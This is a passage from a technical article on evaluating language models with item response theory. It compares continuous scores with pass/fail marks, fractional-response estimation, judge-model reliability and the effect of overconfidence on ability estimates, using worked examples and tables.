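They also drew 50 random subsets of 100 items and measured how much each new model's rank varied. On XSum, the standard deviation of Gemini 2.5 Pro's rank was 17.6 places with average scores and 2.7 with LEGO-IRT. The standard deviation was lower with LEGO-IRT for all five new models on both benchmarks. However, LEGO-IRT placed the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, further from its full-benchmark rank on average than average scores did.

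Fitting several metrics or benchmarks together reduced prediction error by up to 10 per cent. Fitting all seven metrics together improved the predictions of BLEU, and fitting XSum with WMT20 clearly improved the predictions on WMT20. On the three multiple-choice tests, a joint fit predicted right and wrong answers better than separate latent-trait models or the tinyBenchmarks method.

None of these experiments applied a cutoff to the continuous scores, so they don't measure the benefit of keeping the scores continuous. Liao and colleagues also fitted the three pass/fail benchmarks separately from the two continuous ones, so they didn't test LEGO-IRT's most distinctive feature, which is that it can fit both kinds together.

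General ability agreed slightly better with human preferences than single benchmarks did. Forty of the language models also appear on LMArena, a leaderboard built from people's votes between pairs of answers. For these models, Kendall's tau with the leaderboard was 0.651 for general ability, 0.641 for the average score on C-Eval and 0.633 for MMLU. The difference between general ability and C-Eval amounts to ordering about four more of the 780 pairs of models as the leaderboard does. Liao and colleagues didn't report tau for a plain average over the three benchmarks, which would have been the natural comparison.

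Across language models, average BLEU and average BERTScore are positively correlated (0.83 to 0.92), but their offsets are negatively correlated (-0.35 to -0.81). Liao and colleagues suggest that the two metrics may trade off against each other once overall quality is accounted for.

The negative correlation could also come from the published formula, which gives each item one difficulty for all seven metrics. The offsets then have to account for the usual level of each metric. If a typical output scores 0.9 on BERTScore and 0.05 on BLEU, the log-odds are 2.2 and -2.9, and nearly every language model needs a positive offset for the first and a negative one for the second. Because the prior centres all offsets on zero, this shared pattern can appear as a negative correlation. A separate difficulty for each combination of item and metric would remove the ambiguity.

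### One equation for both formats

Fractional-response estimation requires a model of only the expected score, whereas LEGO-IRT requires a full distribution for each kind of score. Papke and Wooldridge (1996), in *Econometric Methods for Fractional Response Variables*, developed fractional-response estimation to study the share of employees who join their company's pension plan. Everyone had joined in about 40 per cent of the plans, so a log-odds or Beta model would have required adjusting the data.

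Papke and Wooldridge took the log-likelihood of a pass/fail variable and put the fraction in its place:

$$\ell = x\log\mu+(1-x)\log(1-\mu)$$

For $x = 1$ or $x = 0$, this is the usual log-likelihood of a pass or a fail. For $x = 0.7$, it isn't the log-probability of anything, but it still works as a criterion, because it is highest when $\mu = 0.7$. Setting its slope to zero, with $\mu$ on a two-parameter logistic curve and item properties known, gives an equation for ability:

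$$\sum_i a_i\,(x_i-\mu_i) = 0$$

If the curve gives the right expected scores, each term averages zero at the true ability, however the scores are distributed around the curve. The estimate therefore converges to the true ability as items accumulate, and scores of exactly zero or one need no special treatment. When all items have equal discrimination, the estimate is the ability at which the expected scores add up to the observed total, which is the rule Balkır and colleagues use in adaptive testing.

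The ordinary standard error is no longer valid, because it assumes that scores vary as much as coin flips. Papke and Wooldridge replace it with a robust one, which measures the actual scatter:

$$SE(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2\,(x_i-\mu_i)^2}}{\sum_i a_i^2\,\mu_i(1-\mu_i)}$$

If the scores lie close to the curve, the numerator is small and so is the standard error. Statistical software could have done all this almost routinely in 1996, but some popular packages converted any fraction to 0 or 1 before fitting, without the user requesting it.

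Takayama and Shimizu apply the same criterion to language models. They sum the contributions to it from marked answers and correct-option probabilities, and estimate abilities and item properties together, with one ability for a respondent who has both kinds of record. Their central assumption is that, for a given ability and item, the expected mark equals the expected probability. Their standard errors allow for dependence between scores from the same respondent or on the same item.

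A small experiment with the same criterion found almost no benefit from probabilities. In *JE-IRT*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2025) represent language models and questions as vectors, and use the alignment between the two to predict whether a model answers a question correctly. They trained one version on marks and another on probabilities, using data from ten language models on MMLU and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. Averaged over six settings, both versions' predictions were 74.1 per cent accurate, with a difference of less than 0.1 points.

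Unlike most of the evidence on continuous scores, this comparison changed only the format. But accuracy is a coarse measure here. It depends only on whether a predicted probability falls on the correct side of one half, which a more precise estimate of a question's difficulty often doesn't change. Yao and colleagues also considered training on several kinds of score at once, but left open how to weight them.

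### Why the two designs disagree

Suppose a respondent takes three items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. It passes the first, which is marked right or wrong, and scores 0.7 and 0.6 on the other two.

In the fractional equation, the expected scores have to add up to 2.3. All three items have the same curve, so the expected score on each is 0.767, and ability is $\log(0.767/0.233) = 1.19$. The ordinary standard error is 1.37. The robust standard error is 0.67 with the small-sample correction that Takayama and Shimizu use, although three scores are too few to make it reliable.

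In the mixed model of LEGO-IRT, with noise $\sigma = 0.5$ and no prior, the equation for ability is

$$(1-\mu)+\frac{0.85-\theta}{0.25}+\frac{0.41-\theta}{0.25} = 0$$

where 0.85 and 0.41 are the log-odds of the two continuous scores. The solution is 0.67. With a cutoff of 0.5, all three items become passes, and a pass/fail model has no finite estimate.

The next table also shows what would happen if the respondent had failed the first item, with the other two scores unchanged.

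| Method | First item passed | First item failed |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional equation | 1.19 | -0.27 |
| Mixed model, noise 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Mixed model, noise 1 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Mixed model, noise 2 | 1.12 | -0.25 |
| Cutoff at 0.5, pass/fail model | No finite value | 0.69 |

Changing one pass/fail mark moves the fractional estimate by almost 1.5 units of ability, but moves the mixed estimate by 0.12 when the noise standard deviation $\sigma$ is 0.5. The fractional equation gives a gap of 0.1 between observed and expected score the same weight in either format. The mixed model converts continuous scores to log-odds, which widens the gaps, and then divides those gaps by the noise variance. Near the middle of the scale, with $\sigma = 0.5$, a gap on a continuous item therefore counts about 16 times as much as the same gap on a pass/fail item.

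The weighting explains nearly all the disagreement. If we give the two continuous scores a weight of 16 in the fractional equation, the weighted average score is 0.661, which corresponds to an ability of 0.67, the same as in the mixed model.

Unequal weights are statistically better when the noise is correctly estimated. A score whose variance is a fraction $k$ of a coin flip's should get a weight of $1/k$, and here $k$ is about 1/16. Papke and Wooldridge's equation is efficient if every score has the same $k$, which is plausible for a single kind of fraction but not for a mixture of marks and probabilities.

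More precise scores aren't necessarily more important, though. Suppose a test has 100 mathematics problems and 100 summaries, with noise of 0.5 on the summaries and equal discriminations. The summaries then supply at least 94 per cent of the information, so a single shared ability measures almost nothing but summarising. An evaluator who cares equally about both skills should estimate two abilities and choose the weights for combining them. The benchmark offsets in LEGO-IRT make that possible.

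Discrimination also affects the weights. If ROUGE scores rise only from 0.3 to 0.5 as ability goes from -2 to 2, a logistic curve through those points has a discrimination of about 0.2. In the fractional equation, a gap on that item has about a fifth of the weight of a gap on an item with discrimination 1, however precise the metric is.

### Adding respondents with another format

Takayama and Shimizu tested equal weighting in simulations in which marks and probabilities had the same expected value. Each simulation had 100 items, and each respondent had five marks or five probabilities per item. The probabilities varied far less than the marks. At an expected value of 0.5, the standard deviation was 0.11 for a probability and 0.5 for a mark. Over most of the scale, $k$ was about 1/20.

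With 100 respondents who had marks, adding 50 with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 with marks. Adding respondents with marks to 100 with probabilities at first made the estimates worse, and the errors fell again only as more were added. Using both kinds of record for the same respondents also led to larger errors than using their probabilities alone.

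A simple calculation reproduces this pattern. Suppose the abilities are known, and $n_b$ respondents with marks and $n_c$ with probabilities are equally well matched to an item. With equal weights, the variance of the item's estimated difficulty is proportional to

$$\frac{n_b+k\,n_c}{(n_b+n_c)^2}$$

When the probabilities are weighted by $1/k$, it is proportional to $1/(n_b+n_c/k)$. The table uses $k = 1/20$ and scales the standard errors so that the value for 100 respondents with marks is 1.

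| Respondents | Standard error, equal weights | Standard error, weighted by precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with marks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 200 with marks | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 with marks, 50 with probabilities | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 100 with probabilities | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 100 with probabilities, 100 with marks | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 100 with probabilities, 1,000 with marks | 0.29 | 0.18 |

By this calculation, the combined sample doesn't beat the original 100 probability respondents until it includes about 1,800 with marks. With suitable weights, extra marks never hurt, so the harm comes from equal weighting, not from mixing formats. Takayama and Shimizu list weights that reflect each format's variability as future work.

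The advantage of probabilities in the simulation is probably too large, for the same reason as in the Beta-IRT simulation. Takayama and Shimizu based the noise partly on how much a language model's probabilities change when evaluators repeat the same query, and this measure leaves out the scatter caused by the model's uneven knowledge.

In the simulations, adding respondents made the ability estimates for the original respondents only slightly more precise, since their own answers stayed the same. Better calibration helps new respondents more, because evaluators can choose which items to give them.

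### MMLU records from two leaderboards

Takayama and Shimizu then combined the MMLU records of the Open LLM Leaderboard and HELM. Of the 6,544 entries, 6,465 had only probabilities, 57 had only pass/fail marks, and 22 were in both sources. They fitted a separate model for each of the 57 subjects. The main gain was that models with only pass/fail marks, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet, were now on the same scale as thousands of open models.

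For the 22 shared models, pass/fail marks usually gave higher ability estimates than probabilities did, because HELM's answers were generated at temperature zero, which breaks the assumption that marks and probabilities have the same expected score. In Miller's true/false example, the average probability was 2/3 and the average mark was 3/4. If the items have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, the fractional equation gives an ability of 0.69 from the probabilities and 1.10 from the marks.

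The shift affects the comparison the method is meant to make possible, because it favors a closed model with only marks over an equally good open model with only probabilities. The 22 shared models could help estimate a correction, but the gap between the sources varied across models and subjects. All 22 also have open weights, so they don't show how large the shift is for closed models.

With item properties held fixed, the shared models' abilities had a typical standard error of 0.126 when estimated from probabilities, 0.502 from marks and 0.175 from both. A few subjects with very uncertain estimates inflate the figure for marks. In most subjects, the standard error from marks was about three times that from probabilities, so one mark held roughly a ninth of the information in one probability. The comparison favours probabilities somewhat, because the item properties came almost entirely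 from probability records.

So adding marks to the probabilities made the ability estimates less precise, as equal weighting did for items in the simulations. If the errors of the two sources were independent, weighting each source by its precision would give a standard error of about 0.12.

With so few marks in the data, the joint fit has little influence on the items. An evaluator could instead calibrate the items on the probabilities alone and then score the 57 remaining models with the item properties fixed, an option Takayama and Shimizu also mention. This keeps noisy marks out of the calibration, but it doesn't remove the shift in ability.

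Takayama and Shimizu's results also show how ability in this model differs from an average score. When they plotted ability against average probability for high school government and politics, models derived from Mistral formed a separate band. After they weighted each item by its discrimination, the bands merged into one curve. This merging follows from the equation for ability, which depends on the scores only through their discrimination-weighted sum, so it isn't evidence that the model families are alike.

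### What a common scale requires

Putting two formats into one equation gives comparable abilities only if some respondents take both benchmarks or some items are given to both groups of respondents. If one group of language models took only the mathematics problems and another took only the summaries, we could add 1 to every ability and difficulty in the second group without changing any prediction. Liao and colleagues had all 70 language models take every benchmark, while the two MMLU leaderboards share their items and 22 of their models.

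The scores also have to reflect the same ability. Takayama and Shimizu checked this by measuring how much of the variation across items a single component explains. It explained 64 per cent in high school psychology but only 21 per cent in high school mathematics, where 121 of the 270 items had an estimated discrimination of zero. When one component explains so little, a single ability describes the scores poorly in any format.

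Even this check depends on the score format. In a simulation with only one true ability, the component explained 49 per cent of the variation for 100 respondents with pass/fail marks, and 100 per cent for 100 respondents with probabilities. With 50 of each, it explained 99 per cent. A mixed dataset can therefore appear to measure one ability only because the probabilities largely determine the result.

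When an item has scores in both formats, its difficulty and discrimination must be the same in both, and the expected scores must match. Violations are hard to detect because format is often correlated with the type of language model. Models that reason at length before answering, for example, tend to have only pass/fail marks. If reasoning helps more on some items than on others, the item properties differ between the groups, and the fitted model may attribute part of that difference to ability.

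The prompts, answer extraction method, and model version should also match, but the two MMLU sources don't guarantee this. Takayama and Shimizu conclude that testing the shared mean directly requires results in both formats from one fixed model under the same prompts and sampling conditions.

Such a test could be small. On 100 multiple-choice items, an evaluator could record the probability of the correct option and draw 25 answers per item at a temperature of 1. The average of the 2,500 pass/fail marks would have a standard error of at most one percentage point, so a three-point gap between it and the average probability would be unlikely to arise by chance. Comparing each item's share of correct answers with its recorded probability would show whether gaps in opposite directions cancel in the average.

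No such test exists for ROUGE scores and right/wrong answers on different items, because no item has both, so the evidence for a common scale has to come from prediction. If a new language model's ability, as estimated from its summaries, helps predict which mathematics problems it will solve, beyond what its mathematics results already show, then the two benchmarks share something that a joint model can use.

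## When pass/fail scoring does as well or better

The case for keeping continuous scores depends on three premises:

1. Among scores on the same side of a cutoff, higher ones are a sign of higher ability.
2. The latent-trait model correctly describes how scores depend on ability.
3. That ability is what the evaluator wants to know.

If a premise of the argument for continuous scores fails, pass/fail scoring can match or beat them. It doesn't always, because the same fault often damages the pass/fail marks too.

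### Does a higher score mean a better answer?

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) point out in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* that ROUGE and BLEU capture the quality of open-ended text poorly. Suppose the reference text is "The drug reduced deaths". A summary that reads "The drug reduced no deaths" contains all four of its words, while "Fewer patients died with the treatment" contains only one. Longer summaries also have more chances to include the reference's words, which helps them on any version of ROUGE that doesn't penalise length. A cutoff doesn't correct these errors. If the score is the share of reference words that appear in the summary, a cutoff of 0.5 passes the false summary and fails the true one.

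Judge models can recognise a paraphrase, but their ratings are often unstable and bunched together. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate the answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating only 70 to 80 per cent of the time. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave even the worse answer in each pair an average of 7 to 8. The table shows how often two of the judges gave a higher rating to the answer that GPT-4 preferred.

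| Judge and scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

With the longer scale, Llama ordered another 11.1 per cent of pairs correctly and another 4.3 per cent wrongly, so its finer distinctions contained some information. InternLM's correct and wrong orderings rose by almost the same amount, so its finer distinctions were no better than chance, and merging its ten grades into five would lose very little. Bunching is still a poor reason to use pass/fail marks, because a cutoff in the middle of the scale would pass nearly every answer.

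Girrbach and colleagues also calculated finer scores from the judges' own probabilities. If a judge gives probability $p_r$ to each rating $r$, its probability-weighted score is

$$S = \sum_{r=1}^{10} r\,p_r$$

Averaging a judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, gives 8.5 when the judge is split evenly between 8 and 9, whereas a single sampled rating would be 8 or 9. Across ten sets of paired answers, this averaging raised the share of pairs ranked correctly from 74 to 80 per cent for Phi-4, from 76 to 80 for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 78 to 82 for Selene-1, a specialised judge. But it lowered the share from 74 to 64 per cent for Qwen3 14B, and it failed completely for Prometheus, another specialised judge, which didn't follow the prompt. An evaluator therefore has to test the method on each judge.

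Newer judges make useful fine distinctions, at least on simple material. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared the models' ratings with averages from 10 to 15 people. The average error was 0.44 when the models used scales of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and 0.55 when they used seven grades.

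Summaries are harder to rate than single sentences. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a reliability of 0.57 for panels of language models rating summaries, compared with 0.93 for panels of people. Both kinds of panel reached about 0.97 when rating sentence similarity. People and language models agreed most on a scale from 0 to 5. A few ordered grades therefore seem a sensible choice when a judge is unreliable, since they lose little information.

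Some judges are also much stricter than others, and a cutoff can magnify the difference. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. The strictest judge's average was 219 points below the most lenient one's, although all 12 correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56). If the same judge scores every respondent, a constant shift in its scores doesn't change the differences between respondents' averages, but it can change their pass rates by different amounts. With a pass mark of 600, 56 per cent of the essays passed on the human scores but failed on those from Amazon's Nova Lite.

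Evaluators can reduce such errors by checking the judge against human scores. In Sunkavalli's tests, subtracting each judge's average error, estimated from ten human-scored essays, reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167. Using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Nova Lite then wrongly failed only 10 per cent of the set, though it wrongly passed another 16 per cent. The correction removes a judge's overall strictness, but neither it nor averaging repeated ratings removes the judge's disagreements about particular essays. Such checks are rare. Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis in which fewer than 8 per cent of language-generation studies that used a judge model explicitly validated it against people.

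Statistics computed from a judge's ratings alone can't replace this check. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fit Samejima's graded response model to judges' ratings to test whether the ratings stay stable when the prompt changes. They treat a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that reliability also depends on how much the rated answers differ in quality. If the error variance is 0.3, reliability is 0.77 when the answers' quality has a variance of 1 but 0.63 when that variance is 0.5, so the same judge would meet the 0.7 cutoff on one set of answers and miss it on the other.

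### When confidence raises the score

Pass/fail scoring has a stronger case when the continuous score is the probability a model gives to the correct option, because that probability depends on the model's confidence as well as its knowledge. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. On MMLU, accuracy rose for all six, but so did the squared error in the option probabilities (the Brier score). Gemma 3 4B's accuracy rose from 49 to 58 per cent, while the average gap between its probabilities and how often the options were right grew from 6 to 42 percentage points.

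Overconfidence can even raise the probability a model gives to the correct option. Suppose two models choose the same options on a test with four options per item, and are right 60 per cent of the time. One gives its chosen option a probability of 0.60 and the other gives it 0.97, and both divide the rest evenly among the other three options. All items have difficulty 0 and discrimination 1.

| | Realistic model | Overconfident model |
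|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Average correct-option probability | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Ability from correct-option probabilities | -0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ability from right/wrong marks | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Average log-probability of the right option | -1.11 | -1.86 |

The overconfident model gains 0.70 units of estimated ability without answering one more question correctly. Scoring only whether the most probable option is correct removes this advantage. So can a different continuous score, such as the log-probability, which penalises a model heavily for being confident and wrong. The right choice depends on whether the evaluator wants to measure only which answers a model gives or also how well its confidence matches its accuracy. Overconfidence distorts scores most when a leaderboard mixes models with and without instruction tuning.

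### When the statistical model misreads the scores

Applying a cutoff to a score can't add information, but it can prevent errors that come from fitting the wrong statistical model to continuous scores. Suppose two respondents take ten items, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. One scores 0.8 on nine items and 0.00001 on the last, perhaps because of a formatting error. The other scores 0.6 on eight items and 0.4 on two. The logit-normal model gives the first respondent an ability of 0.10 and the second 0.24, although the first did better on nine of the ten items. This happens because the score of 0.00001 has log-odds of -11.5, which almost cancels the other nine.

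With a cutoff of 0.5, the first respondent passes nine items and the second eight, so the pass/fail model reverses their ranking. The cutoff limits the effect of one extreme score, but so does the fractional equation, which uses the raw scores and gives the two respondents abilities of 0.94 and 0.24. Doing better than one continuous model therefore doesn't show that pass/fail marks are better than the continuous scores themselves.

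This matters for the main result in favour of pass/fail scoring, which comes from *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026). They studied whether language models answer questions about a local culture better in English or in the local language, using about 80 models and 13 languages besides English. To choose a latent-trait model, they compared the Rasch model, fitted to right/wrong marks, with a continuous response model, fitted to correct-option probabilities. They fitted each one both by maximum likelihood and by sampling plausible parameter values. They divided the answers at random into five parts and predicted each part from the other four.

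The pass/fail model predicted better with both fitting methods. Its prediction loss was 0.515, against 0.553 for the continuous model fitted by sampling. Zhang and colleagues suggest that option probabilities are noisy and poorly calibrated, so right/wrong marks give a more reliable estimate of ability.

However, they were almost certainly predicting right/wrong marks, because two of their measures, accuracy and AUC, require them. AUC is the chance that a right answer has a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. Testing on right/wrong marks favours a model that learned from them. In Miller's true/false example, the average probability of the right answer was 0.67 and the average mark was 0.75. The table shows the loss from predicting each of these numbers for every item.

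| Prediction for every item | Loss on right/wrong marks | Loss on probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67, learned from probabilities | 0.579 | 0.637 |
| 0.75, learned from marks | 0.562 | 0.654 |

Each model is better at predicting the kind of score it was fitted to. The results in *The Masked Advantage* are consistent with this. The pass/fail model had an AUC of 0.829, only slightly above the 0.821 of the continuous model fitted by sampling. Their accuracies were 74.8 and 74.6 per cent, respectively. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so the continuous model seems to have distinguished easy answers from hard ones almost as well but predicted the wrong overall level.

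Other features of the experiment could have hurt the continuous model. Its response distribution, which the paper doesn't specify, may have fitted the data badly. The respondents also included language models with and without instruction tuning, so their probabilities probably reflected different degrees of confidence. In contrast, the DataDecide language models, for which Beta models beat pass/fail ones on several benchmarks, had all gone through similar training.

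The random division into five parts also limits what the result means for ranking. The training data nearly always included other answers from the same language model and other models' answers to the same question, so the test measured how well each method predicts missing marks, which is a reasonable goal for a study of accuracy. An evaluator could test which format gives better ability estimates by estimating abilities from one set of questions in each format, then checking which estimates better predict the models' accuracy ranking on a second set.

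### What extra item parameters cost

A more flexible latent-trait model can correct some misreadings, but benchmarks often have few respondents for estimating its extra parameters. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with 500 items and 134 respondents, each a combination of a language model and the software that runs it. With 134 scores per item, a model with five parameters per item has about 27 scores per parameter. Several respondents may share a language model, which would leave fewer than 134 independent respondents. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions.

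*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of fitting latent-trait models in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. Classical methods sometimes couldn't handle the largest benchmarks. The methods that could gave unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few language models or their abilities weren't normally distributed. Real sets of language models often have both problems because they include clusters of closely related models.

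These results are a reason for caution with any latent-trait model, including one fitted to pass/fail marks. In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu, the standard errors of item properties fell with the square root of the number of respondents for both continuous scores and pass/fail marks, so halving them took four times as many respondents. The errors were always larger for pass/fail marks. When respondents are scarce, simplifying the continuous model makes more sense than discarding part of each score.

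The cost of estimating a separate noise level for each item can be worked out in a simple case. Suppose a linear model has many items with equal slopes and normal noise, and we estimate each item's noise variance from $n$ respondents with known abilities. We then weight a new respondent's scores by one over the estimated variances. Compared with the true variances, this keeps a share of the information equal to

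$$\frac{n-4}{n-2}$$

Estimating a separate noise level for each item keeps 80 per cent of the information with 12 respondents, 90 per cent with 22 and 98 per cent with 102. If all items are equally noisy, equal weights would keep everything, so estimating the extra parameters only loses information. If half of the items have twice the standard deviation of the others, equal weights keep only 64 per cent, and separate noise levels are worth estimating even with 12 respondents. A cutoff at the mean of each item would keep no more than 64 per cent in either case. The calculation leaves out the information lost in estimating difficulties and slopes. It also assumes that the noise is normal, which we can't take for granted, given how badly the variance formula fits in adaptive testing.

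### When the cutoff is the question

Even a precise and correct ability estimate may not answer the evaluator's question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* distinguishes passing 430 of 500 questions from having strong reasoning ability, which is a claim about differently worded questions, other task formats and real use. A continuous score doesn't support that claim any better than a pass count does. Sometimes the evaluator only wants to know the number of passes and doesn't need a continuous score.

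Suppose a company can use a program only if it passes every test. Two language models write programs for 100 tasks, each with 20 tests. The first model passes 19 tests on every task. The second passes all 20 on 80 tasks and none on the rest. Their average scores are 0.95 and 0.80, but the company can use none of the first model's programs and 80 of the second's. A latent-trait model fitted to the average scores would rank the first model higher, which is the wrong order for this company.

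Partial credit can also depend on accidents of test design. If 15 of the 20 tests check that a program rejects invalid input, a program that rejects every input scores 0.75 without doing anything useful.

In safety evaluations, a high average can hide rare but serious failures. Suppose a judge gives 990 of a model's answers a safety score of 1 and the other ten a score of 0. The average is 0.99 and the standard deviation is about 0.10. A normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put fewer than one answer in a million below 0.5, but the actual rate is one in a hundred. Counting the unsafe answers gives the right rate without assuming any distribution.

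Continuous scores can estimate a pass rate more precisely than counting passes does, if the assumed distribution is right. Suppose scores are normal and the cutoff is two standard deviations above the average, so that 2.3 per cent pass. With 100 items, counting passes gives a standard error of 1.49 percentage points. Calculating the pass rate from the scores' estimated mean and standard deviation gives 0.94 points, which counting would need about 250 items to match. The evaluator has to decide whether the gain in precision is worth the risk of assuming the wrong distribution, and for rare dangerous answers it usually isn't.

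Pass/fail verdicts also need checking. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judge models decide whether 600 answers to hard questions were right, given the correct answers. The judges averaged 96.5 per cent accuracy, though the true figure may be a little lower because the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90 per cent of the judge set-ups agreed. Switching to another judge model changed the share of errors that were too lenient by up to 56 percentage points. With a 3.5 per cent error rate, a change of that size moves the pass rate by almost 4 points without changing the judge's accuracy.

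In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 180 short science answers against ten checklist points each and got 4.7 per cent of the individual points wrong. When an answer needed six points to pass, the model's pass/fail decision was wrong for 10 per cent of the answers. It accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that were missing but rejected only 0.1 per cent of those that were present, so its errors mostly let weak answers through. Zhu recommends reporting both error rates for each checklist point. Five of the 130 points caused 25 of the 85 errors, so an evaluator would know which ones to rewrite.

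Reporting the pass rate alongside the continuous result takes almost no extra work once the scores exist, and developers can learn things from the two together that they couldn't learn from either alone. If they see that the first programming model averaged 0.95 with no complete passes, they know to look for a small fault that recurs in every program. The second model's average of 0.80 with 80 complete passes means it either solves a task or gets nowhere.
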